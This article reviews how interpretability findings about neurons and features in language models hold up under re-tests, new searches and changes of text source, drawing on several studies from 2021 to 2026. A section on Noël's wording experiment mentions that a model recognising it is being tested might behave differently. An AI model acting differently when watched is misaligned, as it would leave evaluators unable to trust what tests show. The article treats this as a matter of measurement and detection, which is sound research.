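Suppose two neurons in GPT-2 small responded to colours almost identically. A researcher's first search might rank one slightly higher, and a search on new sentences might rank the other higher, even though both would pass a re-test. A re-test is enough if she claims only that her neuron responds to colours. To claim that it is the colour neuron, she should also find it in a new search, because otherwise other neurons fit that description just as well. Even finding it twice isn't enough, since both sets of sentences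 could contain the same confound, such as word length.

Studies from 2023 to 2026 have used one or both methods. Some examined neurons and others examined other parts of a model's internal state, so "unit" here means either.

### Descriptions written by a language model

In 2023, Huang and colleagues re-tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from about 1,700 whose GPT-4 descriptions scored at least 0.8. The score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from its description. The 1,700 were roughly the top 0.6% of the neurons GPT-4 had described.

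On average, 64% of the new words and phrases that fitted a description made the neuron fire, but only 50% of the strings that made a neuron fire fitted its description. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with neurons at random, so the descriptions contained some information about the neurons. GPT-4's scores for the 300 descriptions did not predict their F1 scores. The correlation was −0.1, although a correlation is hard to detect when all of GPT-4's scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

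Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This makes the 64% look worse, because the neurons stayed at or below zero on more than a third of the words that should have activated them. The 50% is harder to interpret, because some of the unrelated strings may have caused only weak activations, and the figure depends on how many such strings the researchers put in the test.

One of their examples lists 20 strings that activated a neuron described as responding to "color-related words". Only five were colours: green, brown, silver, white and blue. The others included "north", "south", "central", "los", "san", "hawaii", "narrow" and "grandchildren". Many of these occur in place names, as colours do, so the neuron may have more to do with place names than with colour. That would be a new claim, which would need to be tested on new sentences.

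Other errors were also systematic. A neuron described as responding to small or minor changes was about as active on words for large ones. Another, described as responding to days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on" and missed days that did not follow "on". The description named the words in the neuron's strongest examples, but its activation depended partly on the phrase around them.

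Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons. For common concepts, such as numbers and locations, they ranked neurons by how well the concept described them, according to GPT-4. They then copied the top-ranked neurons' activations from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than random ones; number words were the exception. Neurons chosen for their measured activations on the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked this way accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

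By October 2024, researchers were scoring descriptions on text that had played no part in writing them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. They divided a large collection of chat conversations and web pages into three equal parts.
2. A language model read 10 to 20 passages from the first part that strongly activated the neuron, and wrote a description. It repeated this to produce 25 candidates.
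3. From the second part, they took the 20 passages with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones.
4. Another model, called a simulator, predicted the activation at every token of these passages from each description. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, and the researchers kept the best description.

For one neuron in the last layer, five candidate descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while two of the others mentioned technical terms or documents. On average, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

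Testing a description on held-out passages shows whether it fits only the passages it came from. Picking the best of 25 candidates by their scores on the second part still inflates the winner's score there, so a fair estimate of its quality has to come from the third part. A more serious limit is that 20 of the 25 passages were chosen because they activated the neuron strongly. The other five are random and, as with GPT-4's original scores, will rarely include a word that fits the description but does not activate the neuron.

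### Groups of units on held-out text

A neuron may carry useful information even if nobody has described it well, so some researchers re-test neurons without relying on descriptions. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used 4,800 sentence beginnings from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. To make sure each beginning called for one part of speech, they had another language model complete it ten times and kept it only if the original next word and all ten generated ones were the same part of speech.

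They searched for neurons on half of these beginnings. Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's value in steps from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the prediction. For Llama's gated neurons, they used the value that does not pass through the activation function. They kept neurons that were often among the most influential and whose influence varied between parts of speech more than chance would explain. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

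On the other half, they recorded which of these neurons were influential for each beginning. For each layer, they trained a classifier to predict the part of speech from that record alone, using 80% of the new beginnings for training and the remaining 20% for testing. Accuracy averaged 0.84 over the 32 layers and reached 0.91 in the last layer, where the classifier used 97 neurons. Always guessing "noun" would give an accuracy of about 0.42.

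This re-test evaluates the neurons as a group, and it is lenient because the researchers trained the classifier on the new half. A neuron that had favoured nouns in the search could favour verbs in the re-test without lowering the accuracy. To show that each neuron kept its preference, the researchers would have had to fix the link between neurons and parts of speech before the re-test.

When Saki Norouzi and colleagues switched off all 5,228 neurons, the next word changed part of speech in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had picked the neurons partly for their influence on predictions. Switching them off should therefore affect predictions more than switching off random ones, whether or not they have anything to do with grammar. Equally influential neurons with no preference for a part of speech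 would be a better comparison.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied a similar question in the same model, but used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The autoencoder, a network separate from the model, takes the 4,096 numbers that represent each token near the end of Llama 3 8B and converts them into 131,072 features. Nearly all of these features are zero at any one token.

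Researchers used a collection of about 252,000 words and punctuation marks that linguists had labelled with 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they ranked the features on the training portion and kept the smallest group of top-ranked features in which at least one was active on 95% of the relevant words. The groups contained 498 features in total. Most groups passed the re-test on the held-out portion, with at least one feature active on at least 95% of the relevant words.

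The groups were much less good at ignoring other words. Bondielli and colleagues measured this with

distinctiveness = how often the right group is active / sum of how often each of the 17 groups is active

For nouns, for example, the numerator and denominator are both calculated from noun tokens. The value is 1 if only the noun group is ever active on nouns, and about 0.06 if all 17 groups are active equally often. The average was 0.27. If the right group is active on 95% of its words, the denominator, which is the sum of all 17 groups' activation rates on those words, must be about 0.95 / 0.27 ≈ 3.5, so two or three other groups are typically active on the same word.

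The "at least one" rule partly explains why the groups did well on one measure and poorly on the other. Adding a feature to a group can only increase the share of nouns on which the group is active, but it may also make the group active on verbs.

The researchers then tested the groups on short template sentences, such as "There is a dog", with 160 nouns and 20 verbs. The right group was active 94% of the time, but only 19% of all group activations were correct. Some errors came from features that respond to the first token of any text. When the researchers put another word in front of the sentence, these activations moved to the new word.

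Bondielli and colleagues also point out that a small group of features can cover a class such as determiners if each feature responds to a single word, like "the". The held-out text also contains "the", so these features would pass the test without responding to determiners as a class. When the researchers gave every distinct word a random label, as Durrani and colleagues had done, accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.88 on the real labels, so memorised words could explain a good part of the result but not all of it.

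### Searching again

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2026) ran the largest test of whether a new search finds the same units. They used 67 grammatical phenomena from the BLiMP benchmark, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

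Their units belong to the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer at each token. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, and a unit is one of those numbers after one layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a list of 1,600 numbers, which makes 76,800 units. Many neurons contribute to each number, so single neurons may not be as stable as these units.

For each phenomenon, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the end of the sentence. They selected the 1% of units whose values differed most clearly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, doing this separately for two halves of the data with 500 sentence pairs each. Averaged over seven models, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences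 and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the sets shared 1.03% of their units.

The test with shuffled labels shows that the same units did not rank highest just because their values are unusually large or variable. It can't rule out a confound, though, and any confound in BLiMP would be in both halves, because a program generated both from the same templates.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also applied a much stricter standard. They divided the pairs into five parts of 200 and counted only the units found in all five searches. The share of units that met this standard ranged from 21% to 84%, with a median of about 51%.

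They then took the units from one half, set them to zero and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Google's Gemma 3. The result also depends on how they switched the units off. When they replaced the values with an average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points for the chosen units and 5.82 for random ones, which reduces the gap from about six points to two.

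The phenomena with the most consistent units did not have significantly larger ablation effects, so the model does not necessarily rely on a unit that every search finds. The researchers also swapped a noun or verb for another that kept the sentence grammatical, and searched for units that responded to the change. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the 15% to 23% that different kinds of agreement shared, so the agreement units were not purely grammatical.

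### Neurons that pass a re-test but not a new search

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to real feed-forward neurons. They examined Gao and colleagues' (2025) claim that a small set of neurons can be used to tell when a model is making up an answer. They used Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine).

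The model answered each question ten times. The researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, then calculated how much each of the 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output. They then trained a classifier to tell correct answers from made-up ones using as few neurons as possible. The classifier used two to nine neurons, depending on the model and the questions.

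On held-out questions, the classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen made-up answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers did best on biomedical questions and only a little better than guessing on NQ-Open. The chosen neurons therefore passed the re-test as a group.

These neurons may not be the only ones that could do the job. Cavus and colleagues proposed five diagnostic checks, and the table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B.

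| Diagnostic | What the researchers do | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Look for unchosen neurons that closely track each chosen one | More than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons do |
| Resampling | Repeat the search on five random resamples of the training data | Mean Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Another classifier | Rank the neurons with a method that spreads weight over similar ones | Less than 50% of the chosen neurons are near the top | 0% to 25% |
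| Intervention | Switch off the chosen neurons, then random ones from the same layers | The random ones have a similar effect | Accuracy on TriviaQA: 49.6% untouched, 47.2% chosen, 48.2% random |
| Other questions and models | Repeat the search on each collection or model | Mean Jaccard overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

Jaccard overlap compares two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of different members they have in total:

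J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two searches find ten neurons each and six are the same, there are 14 different neurons, so the Jaccard overlap is 6 / 14 ≈ 0.43. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' measure would give 60%. For sets of equal size, a shared fraction s corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of s / (2 − s).

The Jaccard range of 0.45 to 0.69 means that about 62% to 82% of neurons were shared, which is almost entirely within the range of 63% to 95% for the residual-stream units. But the comparison favors the hallucination neurons, because their resamples overlap. Each resample draws from the same questions with repeats allowed, so about 63% of the questions in one are also in the next, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues' halves had no sentence pairs in common.

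The correlation and classifier checks explain why the searches disagreed. The original classifier has an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose two neurons are identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if one neuron gets all the weight and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if the two split it equally, so it doesn't favor including both. If one neuron happens to fit the training data slightly better, it will tend to get all the weight. An L2 penalty is based on the squares of the weights, so it is 1² = 1 for one neuron but only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an equal split, which favors using both. Since 19 of the 22 neurons are closely tracked by others, small changes in the data can easily determine which one the L1 classifier keeps.

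A correlation of 0.7 is strong but leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so not every partner would make a good substitute. The researchers describe their thresholds as practical guidelines, not established limits.

The intervention is the weakest part of the evidence. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 points, but switching off random ones lowered it by 1.4. The reported significance test compares switching off the chosen neurons with no intervention, so it can't show that they matter more than random ones. The drop in accuracy is also odd, because one might expect a model to answer more accurately without its hallucination neurons. One possible reason is that the method kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that were more active on correct answers.

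The two methods disagree most clearly in the results for different collections. The searches on NQ-Open and BioASQ found no neurons in common. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ, so its neurons carried information about made-up biomedical answers even though the BioASQ search did not find them.

### Why more sentences make a search more repeatable

Kryvosheieva and colleagues had 500 sentence pairs in each half, and the colour researcher had five colours and five controls. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the true selectivity of neurons follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a set with n colours and n controls, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is the 0.63 from her original list when n is 5. The correlation between the scores from two separate sets is then

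correlation = 0.2² / (0.2² + 2/n)

If she keeps the top 1% of neurons each time, the table shows how many the two searches will share on average.

| Colours and controls in each set | Correlation between scores | Top neurons found again |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 0.09 | 2% |
| 20 of each | 0.29 | 5% |
| 100 of each | 0.67 | 24% |
| 500 of each | 0.91 | 56% |

With five of each, nearly all the variation in the scores is luck, and the result is barely better than the 1% expected by chance. The neurons' preferences are the same in every row. The exact percentages depend on the invented figure of 0.2, and would be higher if the preferences were stronger.

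Kryvosheieva and colleagues split a benchmark of 40 sentence pairs into two halves of 20 and searched each half for units. The two searches shared only about 2.4% of their units. They attribute the low overlap to the small number of pairs, though the sentences were also more natural and varied than BLiMP's, which may have contributed. Large sets don't guarantee agreement either, since the units found on BLiMP overlapped by only about 5% to 18% with those from other benchmarks for the same kinds of grammar.

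The number of units a search keeps matters too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues scored every unit separately and kept hundreds, so two near-copies could both be included. Cavus and colleagues' classifier kept fewer than a dozen neurons, and adding a near-copy of one of them would have helped little. With more questions, its selection would depend less on luck, but if two neurons are almost interchangeable, settling which is better could take a very large number of questions.

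If the colour researcher repeats her search with ten new words and gets a different neuron, she has learned very little about the original one. She would learn more by measuring the original neuron's selectivity on the new words. If its selectivity is still high, she can look for other neurons with closely matching activations before she calls it the colour neuron.

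## Why new sentences from the same template may not be enough

A held-out set can contain only new words and sentences and still come from the same source as the discovery set. If the same person or program produced both, the second set will have the same peculiarities as the first. For example, if all the sentences describe things that people bought or found, a neuron that responds to colours only in descriptions of objects will pass every test. Some researchers therefore argue that the source has to change too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results suggest the same, since the grammar units they found with half of one benchmark mostly reappeared in the other half but seldom in other benchmarks.

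### One neuron, three meanings

An early demonstration came from researchers at Google. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four datasets through an unmodified copy of BERT:

| Dataset | Content | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages collected for question answering | 58,645 |
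| Wiki | A random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

BERT adds a special token to the start of each input, and researchers often use the last layer's 768 numbers for that token as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron, though the numbers are not units in a feed-forward layer. Each neuron has one value per sentence rather than one per word.

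For neuron 221, the Quora questions with the highest values asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the QNLI passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a battle in September 1940 or talks about a football stadium. In the novels, the examples all described someone taking an object out of something, such as a business card from a pocket. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have had a clear description of the neuron that seemed well supported.

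To find out how common this was, the researchers chose neurons at random and, for each one, took the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values. Two people then looked for a pattern in the ten sentences, such as a shared topic, a shared phrase or a similar length. They did the same for random directions, which are random weighted sums of the 768 numbers, and for sets of ten random sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were random.

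| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real features of the sentences, since random sets of sentences seldom had a pattern. But they usually changed with the dataset, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The samples are small, with five to eight neuron sets from each dataset. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top sentences is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

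Holding out half of the Quora questions would probably not have exposed the problem, because the held-out half also contains questions about songs, and they would probably have ranked highest again.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons, the first being that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from using the 768 numbers, so the sentences that activate a neuron most come from a different region of BERT's internal space in each dataset.

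Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar values. If one question about a song has a high value on neuron 221, others like it probably will too, and the top ten will share a topic even if the neuron has no general connection to songs. Unusual sentences make this worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the changing patterns remained when the researchers removed those questions.

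The third reason is that people see patterns too readily. Some annotators found a pattern in more than 90% of the sets they examined, while others found one in fewer than 60%.

The researchers also looked for links between neurons and words that held in every dataset. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they sorted a dataset's sentences by the neuron's value, split them into five equal groups and counted the token in each group. By chance, the counts would rise or fall steadily through all five groups 1.7% of the time. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four. If the datasets were unrelated, multiplying their four rates would give about 0.5%. Some links therefore do seem to be general, but most of the trends in a single dataset were not.

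They also found that trends agreed more often between datasets with a shared origin. When a token had a steady trend in both QNLI and Wiki, which both come from Wikipedia, the trend went in the same direction about 98% of the time, compared with 80% to 87% for the other pairs of datasets. Someone who found a pattern in one Wikipedia dataset and confirmed it in the other would therefore be too confident that it would hold in novels or on Quora.

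The study by Bolukbasi and colleagues is only indirect evidence about a colour neuron. It used numbers that summarise whole sentences, and these probably depend more on topic and style than an activation read at one word does. It also looked at top examples and did not compare target words with matched control words, so a careful comparison of colours with other adjectives might hold up better.

### The same tasks in 36 wordings

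Noël measured how much a result can depend on wording when everything else stays the same. The experiment concerns directions, which combine the activations of many neurons, so single neurons may be more or less sensitive to wording.

Some researchers want to know whether they can tell from a model's activations that it is being tested, since a model that recognised a test might behave differently in it. They collect activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They score the model by how well this direction separates new test items from ordinary requests, and compare the scores of small and large models.

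Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, which make 36 pairs. The tasks that followed these descriptions were identical, character for character. On four models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, three pairs with the same description of a test gave three different conclusions about size:

| Description of ordinary use | Correlation between score and model size |
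|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job for a user | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within Noël's range.

A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. Noël therefore split the scoring items into two halves, measured the trend for each wording on both, and repeated this with 20 splits. The trends in the two halves correlated at 0.78, so they depended mainly on the wording and not on which items were in the set.

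The directions behaved similarly. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Testing only on new tasks with the same wording would have made the direction look almost perfectly reliable.

The figure of 0.9995 is so high partly because each task appears after both descriptions, so most of the task's effect cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. When Noël analysed another researcher's prompts, which varied more from item to item, the directions computed from two halves of the items had a cosine of 0.93.

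Among the scoring items, the test items were multiple-choice questions and the others were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993 on items it had not seen. A direction could therefore score well by responding to the multiple-choice format, and testing it on new items of the same two kinds would not reveal this.

### Why more items do not help

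Noël found that only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from consistent differences between the four models. Much more came from the interaction between model and wording, which means that the models ranked in a different order under different wordings. In two other model families, the share due to the model was larger but still small, between 2.3% and 13.1%.

The reliability of a comparison between models is the share of variation in their average scores that reflects real differences between them. With k wordings and n blocks of items, it is

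reliability = M / (M + MW/k + MI/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, MW is the variance from models reacting differently to different wordings, MI is the variance from models reacting differently to different items, and R is the remainder. Adding items increases n, which reduces the last two terms but doesn't change MW/k. Since MW was 13.4 times as large as MI, adding items hardly helps. With one wording and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited wordings, with the items unchanged, would raise it to 0.541.

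The colour researcher has the same problem if the gap between colours and controls varies from source to source. Suppose it does so with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that it varies between sentences from the same source with a standard deviation of 0.4 (both figures are invented). With k sources and n sentences from each, the uncertainty in the average gap is

standard error = √(0.5²/k + 0.4²/(kn))

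| Sentences | Sources | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.18 |

She learns more about colour words in general from twelve sentences from four sources than from 1,200 from one. If she uses only one source, she also can't detect the problem from her data. She would calculate the uncertainty from the variation between her sentences, and for 1,200 sentences she would get about 0.01 instead of 0.50. Clark's argument about words also applies to sources.

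Noël deliberately varied the 36 wordings, and more similar ones would have produced less variation. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on which wordings a researcher chooses to include.

### Which changes of wording matter

Some changes in wording have only a small effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on bare statements mostly pointed in a different direction from probes trained on statements with an instruction to judge their correctness. But probes trained with different wordings of that instruction pointed in very similar directions.

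Work on circuits shows that the differences between prompts that matter also vary by model. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits had a lot in common within a group but almost nothing across groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses sentences that mention two people, and the model has to predict the right name. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided mainly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they divided by smaller differences between templates, and in Google's Gemma by still finer details of the prompt.

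A researcher can't tell from reading two templates whether the model processes them differently. If "She bought a red coat" and "He found a red bucket" produce much the same internal processing, their templates are close to being one source, however different they look. The researcher can guard against this by choosing sources that differ in several ways at once, such as novels, product reviews and news reports.

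### Wilam's declared distribution

A researcher could also state exactly what her source of sentences is. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, argues that the two usual sources, templates and corpora, make this difficult. A template fixes the length, the names and the surrounding text, even if nobody decided that these should be part of the claim. In corpus passages, all of these vary, but nobody controls or records how.

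Wilam's method generates prompts from a written list of properties. The study applies it to Python code and OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, because a program can determine exactly what role each word plays in code. For the `for` loop, which repeats a set of instructions, it works as follows:

1. **Declare the distribution.** List everything around the loop that can vary, including the names of variables, the nesting, the length and the neighbouring code. Measure how often each possibility occurs in 253,398 real Python files. A program then draws every property at those rates and records each draw.
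2. **Generate two sets.** Set A contains `for` loops. Set B contains the same token in other roles, such as in a comment, in a piece of quoted text or as part of a name.
3. **Measure ordinary behaviour.** Set C is general code with no particular target. It gives each neuron's mean activation μ and spread σ, separately for 20 kinds of position, which depend on the type of token and how far into the prompt it is.
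4. **Calculate the profile.** Convert each activation x into z = (x − μ)/σ. For each neuron, subtract the mean z on set B from the mean z on set A. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two ordinary spreads more than to the token in other roles.
5. **Draw everything again.** A second draw uses the same eight basic forms of the loop with new names and surroundings. The distance between the two profiles, √(2(1 − cosine)), is the noise unit, and Wilam expresses other differences as multiples of it.
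6. **Run nine checks** before interpreting the profile.

If the profile fails either of the two checks against chance, a researcher cannot use it at all. The other seven checks limit what she can claim from it. The table gives the results for OpenCoder-1.5B at the end of its main training. Wilam ran some checks on all 188 Python constructs (language elements such as loops and built-in functions) and others on only 31 or 8.

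| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the two draws agree? | Yes, with a median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Does the length of the prompt matter? | Yes, for eight statements; it affected 49% of neurons for `for` |
| Does the mixture of properties matter? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the uncertainty intervals wide enough? | Not for 33 of the 188 constructs |
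| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring code? | No, for all eight statements tested |
| Does the profile exceed one from shuffled labels? | Yes, by at least 7.2 times |
| Does it exceed the difference between two halves of one set? | Yes, by at least 6.0 times |
| Does the minimum allowed value of σ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

The result on mixture is the most relevant to the choice of source. Wilam kept the same prompts but weighted some more heavily, as if the recorded properties had occurred at different rates. This typically moved the profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts did, and the shift was smaller than one noise unit for only four of the 188 constructs. Two sources could therefore contain the same kinds of sentence in different proportions and give noticeably different readings.

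### What the method found, and its limits

For each construct, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons with the highest profile values, which is 7,373 of the model's 147,456. For the `for` loop, the two draws shared 87% of these neurons. Python also uses `for` in comprehensions, which build a list in one line. The neurons for loops and comprehensions overlapped by only 25% to 27%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

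In this model, an indented `for` and an unindented one are different tokens. The neurons chosen for these two kinds of loop overlapped by 49%, so the choice did not depend only on the token or only on its role.

Wilam also switched off the chosen neurons for 16 constructs in which the grammar fixes the next token. For 14 of them, this increased the prediction error more than switching off random neurons did. The median extra error was 0.40 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. Only eight of the 16 results were individually significant after correction for multiple tests.

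The two draws come from the same generator, so their agreement is weak evidence about other sources. They share the same eight basic forms of each construct, and Wilam warns that the noise unit leaves out variation between those forms. The study does not compare generated prompts with real code, and it covers one model and one programming language. The rates come from public Python files, while the model's training data covered 607 programming languages.

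Correcting the failure to match neighbouring code moved the profile for `for` by 2.95 noise units and the profile for Python's `with` statement by 5.50. The second shift changed some of the neurons that Wilam would have named for `with`. The log of every draw made it possible to find the matching mistake, which a researcher who collected passages by hand might never have noticed.

For the colour neuron, set A might contain "an orange scarf", and set B might contain "an orange" (the fruit) or "Orange" (the town). Subtracting B would remove any response to the token itself, but not a response to adjectives in general, because "orange" is an adjective only in set A. The researcher would still need control adjectives such as "torn" and "heavy".

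### Other frames, single words and Wikipedia

A much smaller project can also vary where its sentences come from. An independent researcher compared ten abstract terms, such as "censorship" and "immigration policy", with ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano", in Gemma 3 270M. The two groups activated largely different sparse-autoencoder features. But the abstract terms appeared in sentences like "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is", and the concrete ones in sentences like "One of the components of limestone is", so the difference in features could have come from the wording around the terms rather than the terms themselves.

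The researcher repeated the test with the same terms in four neutral frames (such as "Tell me about limestone"), on their own, and in about 280 Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the features active for the two groups, so a low value means a clear separation.

| Text | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.06 |
| Neutral frames | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The terms alone | 0.15 |
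| Wikipedia sentences | 0.33 |

The original sentences accounted for some of the separation, but not all of it. The Wikipedia result is harder to compare with the others because the researcher read the features at the term itself for that result and at the last token for the others.

The individual features were less stable than the overall separation. A feature's preference for concrete or abstract terms when they stood alone correlated only weakly (0.21) with its preference in full sentences. Fifty-seven features favoured concrete terms in at least four of the five frames, and 18 favoured abstract terms in at least four. All 75 were also active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences, but this is a lenient test because the researcher did not check whether they still favoured the same group.

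About 30% of the 57 concrete features seemed unrelated to concreteness. One responded to the letter "m", which several of the concrete words contain. Changing the sentence frame could not reveal this, because the words stayed the same.

### What a failure on another source means

Suppose the colour neuron's selectivity is high in hand-written sentences and in novels but close to zero in news reports. If the reports mostly use colour words in the names of political parties and sports teams, they do not test a claim about adjectives that give an object's colour. If they describe the colours of cars and buildings and the neuron still does not respond, the general claim is wrong. The neuron may still respond to colours in fictional description, but that narrower claim needs its own test.

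Neuron 221 could be a case of this kind. It might respond both to questions about songs and to dated events, in which case each description was incomplete. A trigger can be found only in a dataset that contains it, and Quora has few sentences that open with the date of a battle. Datasets also differed in how strongly their top sentences activated the same neuron. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten values in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence in one dataset had a higher value than every top sentence in the other. Using one threshold for all four datasets might have shown that some of the conflicting patterns were weak responses.

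Some neurons may depend less on the source of the text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that promote one particular next token, such as neuron 892 in GPT-2 large, which promotes " an". The connection between such a neuron and its token is in the model's weights, so it should matter in any text. The study took its examples from the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets, and the strongest examples for each neuron it examined came from at least two of those datasets. It acknowledges that a neuron whose strongest examples all came from one kind of text could still be misleading.

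Every source of sentences favours some uses of language over others. Wikipedia, for example, has few conversations, and novels have few statistics. A test on a mixture of sources depends on their proportions, as Wilam's results show, and even a random sample of a model's training text would contain very few examples of rare uses. The choice of source also has practical limits. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which studies how neurons respond to different senses of a word, needed sentences in which people had labelled the senses, and only one large collection has them. It therefore also checked its results on modern Wikipedia text.

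Wu and colleagues suggest grouping sentences by defining a task as all the inputs that use the same circuit in the model. This could help show which templates are equivalent, but a claim tested on sentences chosen this way could never fail. If the colour researcher dropped every source in which her neuron did not respond, the remaining sources would always support her claim. She has to say which kinds of text the claim covers before she sees the activations.

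## What counts as a fair replication

Someone testing a claim about a neuron can bias the result in either direction without being dishonest, because they have to choose the words, the contexts, the token and the pass mark. The colour researcher may write sentences on which her neuron is almost certain to pass, while a critic may write sentences on which it is almost certain to fail.

A replication repeats a study with new data. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, distinguishes a direct replication, which stays as close to the original method as possible, from a conceptual replication, which deliberately changes something to see how far the effect extends. Repeating an analysis on the same data only checks for mistakes. Rerunning the ten discovery sentences is such a check, since GPT-2 will return the same activations. Putting new colours into "She bought a ___ coat" is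 close to a direct replication, and using sentences from novels is a conceptual one.

Lakens cites the psychologist Sidman's warning that if researchers run only a conceptual replication and it fails, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the changes to the method caused the failure. A critic who tests the colour neuron on news reports should therefore also test it on some new colours in the original template.

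### Tests that are too easy

A neuron that fitted "red" and "blue" by luck will probably fit them again, so a test that reuses those words is too easy. Paraphrasing the old sentences has a similar effect. In "She purchased a red jacket", the only change before the colour is from "bought" to "purchased".

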